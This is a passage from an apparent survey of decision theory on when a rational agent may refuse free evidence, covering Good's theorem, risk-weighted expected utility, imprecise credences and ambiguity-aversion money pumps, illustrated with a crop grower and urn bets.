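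In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to a choice of tax policy. Suppose the US government wants to maximize total income after tax. If it gives each state the tax scheme that maximizes that state's after-tax income, the national total will be at least as high as under any single scheme, because no state does worse and everyone lives in exactly one state. But this reasoning fails if the government also cares about equality between states. Similarly, an agent who dislikes variation between possible outcomes may not want to pick the best option for each answer separately.

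### What the proof takes for granted

Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then maximize expected utility again. He also assumed that the agent will learn the true answer from a partition, which is a list of possible answers of which exactly one must be true. Finally, he assumed that looking at the evidence changes only the agent's credences.

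Some theories drop expected utility maximization to allow for risk aversion or imprecise beliefs. Under these theories, even an agent that fully trusts itself should sometimes refuse free evidence. The other assumptions can fail for an agent that does maximize expected utility.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives examples in which gathering evidence may not help. A prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser conditionalizes correctly but then picks the worst option. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Skyrms also warns against turning the theorem into a rule that one should always wait for more free evidence, because someone who followed that rule and could always get more would never act.

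The assumption about partitions is stricter than the result requires. Suppose the grower hears the forecast on a crackling radio and can't be certain what it was. She expects to end up either 95 per cent sure that it was for a hot summer or 95 per cent sure that it was for a cool one, with an even chance of each. Under the rule Richard Jeffrey proposed for such cases, she keeps her credences in H given each forecast and reweights them by how likely she now thinks each forecast is. Her credence in H will then be either 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, or 0.14. In the first case she plants melons, worth 8.6, and in the second she plants barley. Her expected payoff from listening is 8.3, which is less than with a clear forecast but more than with none.

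Paul Graves proved that the theorem holds for Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms showed that it holds even if nothing is known about how the experience will change the agent's credences, as long as she satisfies what he calls Condition M. This condition is essentially Credal Reflection, which requires her present credence to be the average of her possible later ones.

A graph that Ramsey drew in the 1920s helps to explain why this is enough. It plots the value of the best available option against the agent's credence. For the grower, the graph is flat at 8 until her credence in H reaches 0.8, then rises to 10. Because the graph only bends upwards, a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. If her credence is 0.5 now and will be either 0.1 or 0.9 after she looks, the value of looking is 8.5, halfway along the line joining the values at those two credences, 8 and 9. The value of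 not looking is 8, the height of the graph at 0.5.

*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to a variant of a rule by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The rule represents uncertain evidence by how much more likely the experience would be if one answer were true than if another were. So the grower need not refuse evidence just because it is unclear.

She may have reason to refuse if she expects her beliefs to be influenced in a way she does not regard as learning. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that dangerous rocks are safe. Like the person who knows she will take LSQ, he violates Condition M, and he has good reason to avoid the song.

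### Doubting one's own updating

Many people have reason to doubt how well they will handle evidence. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth observes that Good's proof requires the agent not only to conditionalize but to be certain that it will.

Neth thinks that it is usually unreasonable to be certain that you will conditionalize. A stroke could prevent someone from conditionalizing, and psychologists have found that people often ignore base rates or commit the gambler's fallacy. Someone who was certain that she would conditionalize would have to stay certain even after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs reasoning, because conditionalizing can never raise a credence of zero. The arguments for conditionalization do not require this certainty, because they show at most that she ought to conditionalize or plan to. She can plan to conditionalize without being certain that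 she will, just as someone can plan to run a race while admitting that she may not finish.

Suppose the grower thinks there is a probability *e* that she will plant melons after a cool forecast, perhaps because she will talk herself into expecting a hot summer. By her present credences, melons are then worth 1 and barley 8, so the mistake would leave her 7 worse off. Half of the forecasts are for a cool summer, so reading the forecast is worth 8.5 − 3.5*e*. If *e* is more than 1/7, or about 14 per cent, reading is worth less than 8, and she should plant barley without reading the forecast.

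If she made the opposite mistake, distrusting a hot forecast and planting barley anyway, she would lose only what the forecast could have gained her. Even if she were certain to make this mistake, reading the forecast would still be worth 8. She therefore has reason to refuse evidence she may overreact to, but not evidence she may merely fail to use.

In one of Neth's examples, even a tiny chance of a mistake is enough to justify refusing free evidence. Ann knows that a coin is fair. She can bet on either side for its second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline to bet. Before deciding, she may see the result of the first toss, but she fears that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second toss will land the other way. She would then take a bet that she now expects to lose her 50 cents on average. Since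 the first result cannot help her, she should not look.

Neth proves that anyone with any doubt that they will conditionalize has reason to refuse free evidence in some possible decision. The proof assumes that the person's updating mistakes are unrelated to which option is actually best, so it excludes people whose departures from conditionalization tend to favor the best option. The calculation for the grower makes the same assumption.

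The idea is to find a bet that the person will accept only if she makes the mistake. Suppose the grower's only worry is that her credence in H after a cool forecast might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. Consider a bet that is void if the forecast is hot, and otherwise gains 4 if the summer is hot and loses 1 if it isn't. After a cool forecast, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 at a credence of 0.3 but −0.5 at 0.1. By her current credences, reading the forecast can only lead her to accept a bad bet. But the mistake wouldn't affect her choice of crop, because she would still plant barley at 0.3. Doubt about her updating can therefore make evidence less valuable, but she need not refuse it every time.

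This plausibly explains some familiar behaviour. A teacher who marks essays without looking at the names may fear giving too much weight to a student's earlier grade. Someone may decline a blood test because a small change within the normal range could lead to needless treatment. Neth admits that there are other explanations, such as fear of bad news, and has no conclusive argument that this one is correct.

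The patient with the envelope could offer the same defence, but she would need to have very little trust in herself. She takes the drug if she shreds the envelope, so taking it despite a negative result would leave her no worse off. Refusing the drug after a positive result is the mistake that could hurt her. If this were her only worry, she would need to think she was more than 56 per cent likely to make that mistake for the defence to work.

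When *e* is high enough, the grower's refusal is sensible because she expects a fault, and she need not be at fault for expecting it if her evidence supports it. She may even pay a small fee not to see the forecast, although she could have read it, planted barley and kept the money. Gustafsson's money pumps do not count against her, because they assume an agent that trusts itself to remain rational. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) similarly argues that uncertainty about how one will react to evidence can lead to a sequence of choices that guarantees a loss, and that such a sequence does not always show irrationality.

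### Evidence one cannot identify

Ahmed and Salow describe a case, adapted from an example by Timothy Williamson, in which looking is a bad idea even for someone who is certain that she will conditionalize. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A viewer who glances at it can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one position. If it points to 52, she learns only that it points to 51, 52 or 53.

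Before she looks, she considers all 60 positions equally likely. She can buy a bet that the hand points to an odd number, or one that it points to an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, she declines both, because each has an expected loss of 10 cents. If she looks when the hand is at 52, she can rule out all but three positions, two of which are odd, so her credence in an odd number rises to 2/3. She buys the bet on odd and loses 60 cents. If the hand points to an odd number, she instead buys the bet on even and also loses 60 cents. She knows all this beforehand, so she should not look.

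She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know precisely what her evidence is. If she knew that it was exactly "51, 52 or 53", she could infer that the hand was at 52, because no other position would give her that evidence. But as far as she can tell, the hand may be at 53, in which case her evidence would be "52, 53 or 54". The things she might learn also overlap, so they don't form a partition, and Good's proof doesn't apply.

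One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow do not try to refute this, but point out that it is far from obvious, whereas the advice to look before you leap seems obvious. Another objection is that people cannot act on credences they don't know they have. Ahmed and Salow answer with an old story about a dog that reaches a fork with three paths, smells no trace of its prey on two of them and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief about where the prey went, even if it does not know it has beliefs.

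A weaker version of the objection is that she would notice which bet she was about to buy and could infer that it was the wrong one. To block this inference, Ahmed and Salow suppose that she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, without noticing the difference. She then identifies odd positions exactly, but when the number is even, she still thinks it is 2/3 likely to be odd. She buys the bet on odd in either case, so she can't learn anything from her choice. She is equally likely to win 40 cents or lose 60, so looking still loses her 10 cents on average.

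The details of her eyesight matter more. If she looked when the hand was at 52 and had credence 0.8 in that position and 0.1 in each neighbour, she would buy the winning bet, and looking would be a good idea. Ahmed and Salow reply that whenever she gives each neighbour a credence above 1/4, there is some price for the bets at which looking is a bad idea. Their argument requires only that such a viewer be possible, and these credences would be reasonable for someone who, in a long series of guesses, had been right a third of the time and never wrong by more than one position.

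Das argues more generally in *The Value of Biased Information* that three attractive claims conflict: free evidence is always worth having, evidence can include facts about the external world, and one should conditionalize. For instance, when the viewer gets a longer look at odd numbers, she can be sure beforehand that looking will raise her credence in an odd number, so she violates Credal Reflection.

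If conditionalizing is the right response to a glance at the clock, her later self will respond correctly to the evidence and still lose money, so she isn't guarding against irrationality by refusing to look. But conditionalization may be the wrong rule here. Ye blames conditionalization for the loss in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* and notes that it also fails to maximize the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs when the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Dmitri Gallow has proposed that she should instead conditionalize on the fact that she is updating on a certain piece of evidence.

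Ye uses a clock with four positions. Suppose the viewer correctly identifies what she has seen 80 per cent of the time and is one position off the rest of the time, equally often in each direction. If she takes her evidence to be what a hand at 1 would produce, Gallow's rule gives her credence 0.8 that the hand is at 1, and she bets on odd. By following this rule, she can expect to gain 20 cents from looking, whereas an ordinary conditionalizer can expect to lose 40. On Gallow's account, a conditionalizer who refuses to look is protecting herself from a faulty rule, much as the grower protects herself from wishful thinking.

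### When looking changes something else

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* presents four cases in which an agent should refuse free evidence even though it will conditionalize and maximize expected utility. In the simplest, adapted from Bradley and Steele, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. Before choosing, she can read a plot summary that reveals the villain, but this would spoil the novel and lead her to choose the biography. She can reasonably refuse. The summary costs no money, but it isn't free evidence in Good's sense because knowing the villain makes one of her options worse.

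In another of Schwarz's cases, someone can look out of the window to check for rain before she chooses between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor has put either $1 in the black box, after predicting that she would look, or $2 in the white box, after predicting that she wouldn't. The other box is empty. Her credence that the predictor expected her to look is 0.5. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the money is in the black box and takes that one. But looking can't change what is in the boxes, so by her credences before looking, the black box has an expected payoff of only 50 cents.

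She changes her mind because she learns that she has looked, and she learns this whatever the weather. Her present credence of 0.5 is therefore not the average of the credences she might have after looking. The case is a counterexample to the simple advice to gather free evidence, but it violates the condition that Skyrms uses for his more general theorem.

The third case is harder to dismiss. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. A friend who saw where the money went offers her a note saying which box it is in, and she is 90 per cent confident that the note is correct. If she reads the note, she will follow it and can expect 90 cents, whereas she can expect the full dollar if she leaves it unread.

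She is certain that whichever box she takes without reading the note will contain the dollar, so choosing without it is worth a dollar to her. Good's formula would value that choice at only 50 cents, because before she chooses, each box seems equally likely to contain the dollar. She is right to decline the note because she is more likely to find the dollar without it.

Schwarz's last case is a version of Newcomb's problem. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the results are likely to be given that she performs it, recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

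Now suppose she may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor has taken this into account. Whatever she sees, she will then take both boxes, since that gets her $1,000 more. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so under evidential decision theory she should not look. Skyrms had already used a case like this to show that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

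Whether her refusal is a fault depends on which decision theory is correct. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only what her acts can cause, and neither looking nor taking both boxes affects what is already inside. Its defenders can say that she gives up useful information to avoid bad news. Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that people who refuse to look tend to leave with a million dollars.

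Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory if the evidence only tells the agent about the state of the world and does not affect the value of the outcomes. Schwarz is unconvinced, and both of his cases with the black and white boxes assume causal decision theory. He thinks the theorem requires at least that each answer be equally likely whether or not the agent looks, and that each option be equally good, given an answer, whether or not the agent has learned that answer. Even these conditions do not rule out the psychologist case, in which how the agent chooses is connected to where the money is.

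### Following the plan that is best beforehand

Ahmed and Salow think a safer principle, which they call Conditionality, lies behind the advice to look before you leap. On this principle, a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. In the grower's case, this means choosing among all four plans in the table instead of only the two that ignore the forecast. The four include those two, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the best of the two. This reasoning assumes only that the grower can rank the plans consistently, not that she maximizes expected utility.

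She could benefit from the forecast without reading it, by telling a neighbour to plant melons if the forecast is hot and barley if it is cool. Reading the forecast herself is another way to carry out this plan, provided she will then do what she planned. The person looking at the clock won't. Before looking, she would rather make no bet than bet the way she will after looking.

Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak, because someone who decides at once can claim to have made her action depend on a question whose answer she already knows. Conditionality also applies only to partitions, so it doesn't help with evidence like that from the clock.

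Ye's own principle is that an agent should prefer a more informative free source of evidence to a less informative one, if it is certain that it will follow whichever available plan is best beforehand. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second, but not the other way round. For example, the grower's forecast is right 90 per cent of the time. Reversing one forecast in eight at random would make it right 80 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the 80 per cent forecast could never reproduce the 90 per cent one, so the original is more informative. The weaker forecast would be worth exactly 8 to the grower, because melons would be no better than barley even after a hot forecast.

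Ye proves that a more informative source allows every pattern of action that a less informative one allows, and in some decisions allows more. A pattern here is how often the grower plants each crop in hot summers and in cool ones. Having more patterns to choose from cannot make her worse off by her present standards if she will follow the one that now seems best. She doesn't need to know how she will update her credences.

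Someone who conditionalizes on a partition and maximizes expected utility meets this requirement automatically. After a cool forecast, she compares the crops using only her credences about what happens if the forecast is cool, and those same credences determined this part of the best plan. Good therefore did not need to mention planning. If the evidence does not form a partition, or she doubts that she will conditionalize, her later choice can differ from the plan.

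Ye takes no position on whether rational people must be resolute, so the principle does not show that the grower is wrong to refuse the forecast if she can't trust herself. If she overreacts to a cool forecast, she will be confident of a hot summer, and following her plan will mean planting the crop that then looks worse to her. The resolute academic faces a similar difficulty when she must turn down contract C although she prefers it. But the grower has an additional reason to keep to her plan. She knew beforehand that being so confident of a hot summer after a cool forecast would be a mistake, and if she remembers this, she has reason to doubt that melons are better. If she doesn't expect to remember it, she can leave the planting to her neighbour and still get 8.5. Refusing the forecast makes sense only if she can neither trust herself to keep to her plan nor leave the planting to her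 neighbour.

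## Refusing evidence out of aversion to risk or ambiguity

A grower who fully trusts herself may still turn down the forecast if she gives extra weight to the worst that could happen. She believes the forecast, and she will conditionalize on it and then plant whichever crop she ranks higher. Good's theorem does not apply to her because she does not rank her options by expected utility. Her refusal might show a fault in how she chooses, a fault in how she treats evidence, or no fault at all.

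### Adding up from the worst outcome

One way to calculate an expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each step up in utility, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Before the grower reads the forecast, melons give her 0 at worst and a 0.5 chance of 10 more, so their expected utility is 5.

Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, changes one step of this calculation. Before multiplying, the agent passes each probability through a risk function r, which represents how much the chance of an improvement counts for her. If the possible utilities of X, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and pₖ is the probability of getting at least uₖ, then

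REU(X) = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) < p for every p between 0 and 1, the rule gives less weight to possible improvements and more to the worst case. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, call an agent with such a function risk-avoidant, and their main example is r(p) = p².

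An agent with this risk function can value every dollar equally and still prefer $5 for certain to a fair coin toss for $10, because she scores the coin toss at only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. She can also have Allais's preferences. With prizes of $1,000 and $2,000 in place of $1 million and $5 million, she prefers Lottery 1 (which she scores at 1,000) to Lottery 2 (990.1), but Lottery 4 (20) to Lottery 3 (12.1).

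Suppose the grower has this risk function too. Without the forecast, melons score 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and barley scores 8. After a hot forecast, her credence in a hot summer is 0.9, so melons score 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and she plants them. After a cool forecast she plants barley. If she reads the forecast, she therefore has a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing, a 50 per cent chance of 8 and a 45 per cent chance of 10. Beforehand, she scores this at

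r(0.95) × 8 + r(0.45) × 2 = 7.22 + 0.405 = 7.625.

Not reading it scores 8, so she would give up as much as 0.375 to leave the forecast unread.

Her ranking changes because the risk function weights small and large probabilities differently. After a hot forecast, melons carry a 10 per cent risk of getting nothing and a 90 per cent chance of gaining 2 over barley. Before the forecast, both probabilities are half as large. Halving the 90 per cent chance cuts its weight to a quarter, from 0.81 to about 0.20, but halving the 10 per cent risk cuts its weight only by about half, from 0.19 to just under 0.10. Planting melons is therefore just worth the risk after a hot forecast, but planning beforehand to plant them if the forecast is hot is not.

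She would refuse to read the forecast only if it were right between about 89 and 94 per cent of the time. Below that range, she would plant barley whatever the forecast, so reading it would do no harm. Above it, she would want to read the forecast. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Buchak observed more generally that an agent of this kind refuses evidence only if it is informative enough to affect what the agent does, but not too decisive.

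### The risk of being misled

Buchak explains this in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) by noting that evidence can be misleading. In the practical sense, evidence misleads an agent if it leads her to do something that turns out worse than what she would have done without it. A hot forecast followed by a cool summer would mislead the grower in this way. Buchak holds that looking for more evidence is not instrumentally rational when the possible gains from good evidence do not make up for this risk.

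For an expected-utility maximizer, the gains always at least make up for the risk of loss. But with r(p) = p², the grower's 5 per cent risk of losing 8 counts for 0.78, while her 45 per cent chance of gaining 2 counts for only 0.405.

On this account, she objects to the gamble she would take after hearing the forecast, and her attitude to evidence is not at fault. She agrees that a hot forecast would make a hot summer 90 per cent likely, and she would act on that. Any fault lies in her choice rule or her planning.

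The best evidence of a fault is that the grower follows a dominated strategy when she pays 0.3 to leave the forecast unread. She could read it and plant barley whatever it predicted, which would score 8. If she pays, she still plants barley but ends up with 0.3 less in every kind of summer. Buchak can reply, as she does to money pumps, that ignoring the forecast isn't really an option for the grower if she knows that she will want to plant melons after reading it.

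A resolute grower could read the forecast and still plant barley. But the forecast would then be useless to her, because by her own scoring the best of her four plans is to plant barley whatever the forecast. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that resolute choice restores the advice to gather free evidence, but they consider this a somewhat trivial vindication. The grower saves her fee but gains nothing from the forecast. Ye mentions other reasons for a risk-averse agent to be resolute. Johanna Thoma has argued that resoluteness brings the agent's preferences about single gambles into line with her preferences about long series of them, and Buchak has suggested that it suits a view of the agent as one person extended over time rather than a succession of selves.

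Anyone with Allais's two preferences has a reason to refuse evidence in one of the two choices, whether or not they follow Buchak's formula. If they learn that the ticket is among the first eleven, both choices are between the same two prospects, so they can't keep both preferences. They will switch in one of the choices, and in that choice they would rather not find out. The gambler in Allais's two-stage draw paid not to learn whether the winning ticket was among the first eleven, because if it was, she would have wanted the sure $1 million. With r(p) = p², the switch is instead from Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, which scores about 1,653 once the gambler knows that the ticket is among the first eleven.

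Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that every theory permitting violations of the independence axiom can lead agents to refuse free evidence, provided that they look ahead and are not resolute. Anyone who thinks refusing free evidence is always irrational therefore has to reject Allais's preferences or require people to be resolute.

### Accuracy for a risk-avoider

Buchak also distinguishes practical reasons from epistemic ones, which concern having accurate beliefs. Even if the grower has practical reason not to read the forecast, she might still have epistemic reason to read it. Avoiding evidence would then always be a failing in at least one sense. But Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, an agent can have epistemic reason to avoid evidence too.

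They begin by assuming that we can assess an act of inquiry by how it affects the accuracy of a person's beliefs. For example, a scientist should not run a quick test that would destroy her only sample if she could otherwise analyse it conclusively later. They then argue that a risk-avoider should pursue accuracy in the same risk-weighted way as everything else. Buchak treats an attitude to risk as part of how a person pursues her goals, so it should not disappear when the goal is accuracy. Practical and epistemic advice should also agree for someone who cares only about accuracy.

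The argument also needs a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score, which is minus the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Campbell-Moore and Salow require that a rational agent regard her own credence as her best estimate of the truth, since she would otherwise have reason to abandon it without new evidence. The Brier score fails this requirement for a risk-avoider. With r(p) = p², someone with credence 0.65 would score that credence at about −0.30 and a credence of 0.5 at −0.25, because a credence of 0.5 is only 0.5 from the truth whether the proposition is true or false. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use a modified score, which divides the Brier score by either the credence or one minus the credence, whichever is larger.

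In their example, a person has credence 0.65 in a proposition X. She can find out whether E is true, which she considers as likely as not. Her credence in X will rise to 0.7 if E is true and fall to 0.6 if it is false. By the modified score, her possible results are:

| | E true, X false | E false, X false | E false, X true | E true, X true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
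| Accuracy if she finds out | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy if she doesn't | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

In the first and third columns, the evidence moves her away from the truth. It also makes her worst possible result worse. With r(p) = p², finding out scores −0.470 overall and not finding out scores −0.455, so she has epistemic reason not to find out. An agent who maximized expected accuracy would never reach this conclusion, because Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that, for a suitable measure, relevant evidence always increases expected accuracy.

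The result does not depend on the details of the modified score. For this risk function, Campbell-Moore and Salow show that the person would rather move to a credence of 0.7 without evidence than find out whether E is true. But she prefers her own credence of 0.65 to 0.7 on grounds of accuracy, so she must also prefer keeping it to finding out. They prove that similar cases exist for every smooth risk function that gives improvements less weight than their probability.

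These cases involve weak evidence, but the grower's forecast is strong. Whichever forecast she reads, she will have credence 0.9 in one kind of summer, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. By the modified score, reading it is worth −0.18 and not reading it is worth −0.5. The grower therefore has epistemic reason to read the forecast and practical reason not to, as Buchak's distinction allows. The argument shows only that a risk-avoider will not always have epistemic reason to look at the evidence.

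A defender of Buchak could deny that people should be averse to risk when they pursue accuracy. She would then need to explain why people may be risk-averse about money and health but not about accuracy. She could also object to the measure of accuracy. Richard Pettigrew has shown that no single measure can make both an expected-utility maximizer and an agent with r(p) = p² regard their own credences as best. The measure must therefore vary with a person's attitude to risk, and Campbell-Moore and Salow admit that this weakens one attraction of Buchak's theory, its separation of attitudes to risk from values.

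On one permissive view, an inquiry is acceptable if at least one reasonable combination of risk function and accuracy measure favors it. Gathering evidence would then always be permissible, since maximizing expected accuracy is surely reasonable, but it would not always be required.

Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether risk-avoidance is irrational after all or whether there may be nothing wrong, even epistemically, with avoiding relevant free evidence. Their argument gives no independent reason to choose between these conclusions, so someone who finds Allais's preferences clearly reasonable can accept the second.

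### Unknown odds

The grower knows the odds she faces. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to care whether they know the odds. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) presents his case with two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the known urn are red, and the mix in the other urn is unknown. A gambler may choose one of three tickets. The first pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is red. The second pays $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and the third pays $100 if that ball is black. An ambiguity-averse gambler prefers the first ticket to each of the others.

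No single credence fits this preference. If she prefers the known urn to a bet on either red or black from the unknown urn, her credence in each colour there should be below 0.5. But one of the two colours must come up, so her two credences should sum to 1. Buchak's rule does not explain the preference either, because an agent with precise credences would still prefer whichever ticket she thought more likely to win.

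Some philosophers conclude that her beliefs about the unknown urn are imprecise and represent them with a set of probability functions. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes the functions as members of a committee, each with precise credences. One member may be sure the ball from the unknown urn will be red, another may be sure it will be black, and others will be somewhere in between.

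The agent then needs a rule for choosing when the committee disagrees. Under a cautious rule called gamma-maximin, she rates each option by the lowest expected utility any member assigns it, then picks the option with the highest rating. If she values every dollar equally, the lowest value any member gives a ticket on the unknown urn is $0, while every member values the ticket on the known urn at $50. She therefore has Ellsberg's preferences.

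### Evidence that makes beliefs less precise

Learning something can turn a precise credence into an imprecise one, which philosophers call dilation. In Bradley and Steele's example, urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but a bettor has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The bettor can take a bet that wins her 3 if the marble is black and loses her 1 if it is white.

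Before learning which urn the coin selected, every committee member has credence 0.5 in black, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal shortage in the other. The bet has an expected utility of 1, and she would take it. If she learns which urn the coin selected, whether X or Y, the surplus and shortage no longer cancel out. Her credence in black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the expected utility of the bet ranges from −1 to 3.

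Suppose she can find out for free which urn it is before deciding whether to bet. If she follows gamma-maximin, she can foresee that she will then decline the bet, because its lowest expected utility will be −1 and declining is worth 0. Finding out is therefore worth 0 to her, while betting without finding out is worth 1, so she would pay any fee below 1 to avoid finding out.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave a similar example in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). Bradley and Steele credit them with showing that imprecise credences can lead an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue that an agent who represents her uncertainty with a set of probabilities may be better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what she is trying to predict.

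Gamma-maximin is easier to blame than the way the bettor updates her beliefs. She now wants to accept the bet, but gamma-maximin will have her decline it whichever urn she hears about. To update, she has every committee member conditionalize separately, which is the usual rule for imprecise credences. Bradley and Steele keep this rule and do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon it. The wider range also seems right, since she then knows which urn the marble came from but knows nothing about what that urn contains.

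The committee can choose ignorance even though Good's theorem applies to each member separately, because neither member controls what the committee will do later. Suppose one member is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she alone could decide, she would bet after hearing "X" and decline after hearing "Y". By her credences this plan is worth 1.5, so she would prefer finding out to betting blindly. The member who is sure that they are all in urn Y would also prefer finding out, but would bet only after hearing "Y". If both know that the committee will follow gamma-maximin and decline the bet, however, both will vote to pay for ignorance.

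### Permitting the payment without requiring it

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better by every committee member's credences. Once the bettor learns which urn it is, some members favor betting and others favor declining, so either choice is permissible.

This makes it harder to say beforehand what finding out is worth, because the agent can't predict what she will do. For the member who thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, betting only on X would be worth 1.5, betting in both cases 1, declining in both cases 0, and betting only on Y −0.5. Betting without finding out is worth 1, minus any fee. Bradley and Steele say that one option is better by a member's credences only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. If the fee is small, neither finding out nor paying for ignorance is better in this sense,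 and the agent may do either.

They prove that an agent who follows this rule may always accept free evidence. Whatever she learns, the act that is then best by a given member's credences will be permissible. So one possible value of finding out, by that member's credences, is the value of choosing that act each time. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not finding out, so not finding out can never be better in the sense the rule requires.

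Bradley and Steele thought it irrational at first sight to pay to avoid free evidence. In response to their result, they require only that a good rule never force an agent to avoid free evidence, though it may permit the agent to do so. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better. An agent that keeps a complete ranking has to violate Independence to accommodate imprecise credences, and can then strictly prefer paying to avoid the evidence. Ye notes that Das has since proposed a rule for imprecise credences under which free evidence is always worth having.

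The permission is so broad that the bettor in their example may pay 1.2 to avoid learning which urn it is, although every committee member agrees that the bet is then worth only 1. Every member therefore expects her to lose 0.2 overall, when she could have learned which urn it was for free and declined the bet. The rule allows this because she might have made a worse choice after learning. Like the graduate with a preferential gap between two careers, she may choose a bad result but is not forced to. Petersen's proofs that agents with gaps can avoid such losses do not settle her case, because they assume precise credences.

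### The money pump of 2026

Elga and Gustafsson argue that even ambiguity-averse agents with complete preferences are exploitable. Earlier arguments made stronger assumptions. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 proof assumes that agents expect rational choices even after an irrational one, and a 2009 example from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein assumes that agents choose naively. Elga and Gustafsson's argument avoids both assumptions and does not depend on any particular way of representing imprecise beliefs.

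The argument applies to anyone who prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and prefers a bet against H to a bet against U, when all the bets have the same prizes. For the gambler with Ellsberg's urns, H can be the proposition that the ball from the known urn is red, and U that the ball from the unknown urn is red. Someone who preferred the unknown urn both times would be ambiguity-seeking, and the argument applies to her too, with H and U swapped.

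Elga and Gustafsson assume that the gambler's preferences are complete and transitive and remain so when she learns something. They also assume a principle they call Learning Elimination, which says that once she has learned something, her preferences between bets depend only on what the bets would pay in the cases that are still possible. For instance, if she learns that the winning number in a lottery is either 5 or 18, she should compare two tickets only by what they pay on 5 and 18.

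The first half of the argument shows that her preference will reverse. Suppose a referee draws a ball from each urn and will announce whether the two colours match. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn will pay exactly the same, so she will be indifferent between them. The same is true of the two bets on black. If the colours don't match, there are two possibilities:

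- She finds red from the unknown urn at least as good as red from the known urn. Whatever the referee announces, the unknown urn is then at least as good a bet on red, although she now prefers the known one.
- She still prefers red from the known urn. But since the colours differ, that bet now pays in the same cases as black from the unknown urn, and red from the unknown urn pays in the same cases as black from the known urn. She must therefore prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn. The reversal then concerns the bets on black.

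This is another case in which evidence makes the odds less clear. After the announcement, she knows either that the ball from the known urn is the same colour as the other ball or that it is the opposite colour, so she no longer has a reason to consider either urn safer.

The second half of the argument shows how the reversal leads to a loss. Suppose the reversal concerns the bets on red, and the gambler would rather pay $2 for the known-urn ticket than have the unknown-urn ticket for free. She holds the known-urn ticket, which comes with a $1 charge. A dealer offers to end the matter at once for another $1. If she refuses, she will hear the announcement, and the dealer will then offer her the unknown-urn ticket with no charge.

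She foresees that she would accept this later offer because, whatever the referee announces, she will find the unknown-urn ticket at least as good as the known-urn ticket, and so better than the known-urn ticket less $1. Refusing to pay now would therefore leave her with the unknown-urn ticket, which she currently likes less than the known-urn ticket less $2. So she pays the extra dollar, though she could have kept both her ticket and the dollar by turning down both offers. Because she gets no further offers once she pays, the argument needs only the weaker form of backward induction that Gustafsson uses elsewhere.

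A different sequence of trades would exploit a naive or myopic gambler. She starts with the unknown-urn ticket and a small bonus, trades them for the known-urn ticket less a small charge, and after the announcement swaps that for the unknown-urn ticket without the bonus.

The second half of the argument applies to anyone whose preference will reverse in this way, including the risk-averse grower. Before the forecast, she prefers planting barley to the plan of planting melons if the forecast is hot and barley if it is cool. After a hot forecast she will prefer that plan, and after a cool one she will be indifferent, since both options then mean planting barley. The same is true of the bettor who follows gamma-maximin, who now prefers betting to declining but will prefer declining whichever urn she hears about.

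### What the gambler can say

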